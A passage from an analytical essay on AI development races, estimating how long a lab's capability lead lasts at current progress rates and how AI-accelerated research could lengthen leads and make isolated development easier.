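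The time rivals need to catch up after a release determines how long one developer has the new ability to itself, but it does not enlarge the jump. At the present pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lead amounts to about 5 points. AI could greatly increase that number by speeding up research. Zvi reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had warned prospective shareholders that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

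Faster research would also make isolated development easier. At ten times the present speed, a component that now takes three years to mature would take less than four months, which is about as long as OpenAI kept a clear lead in reasoning models. Rivals whose AI was equally good at research would also find the component sooner, so the leader would gain this advantage only if its AI was better than theirs or if it withheld its best model. The leader would also have fewer employees who knew the method and might leave to start their own company.
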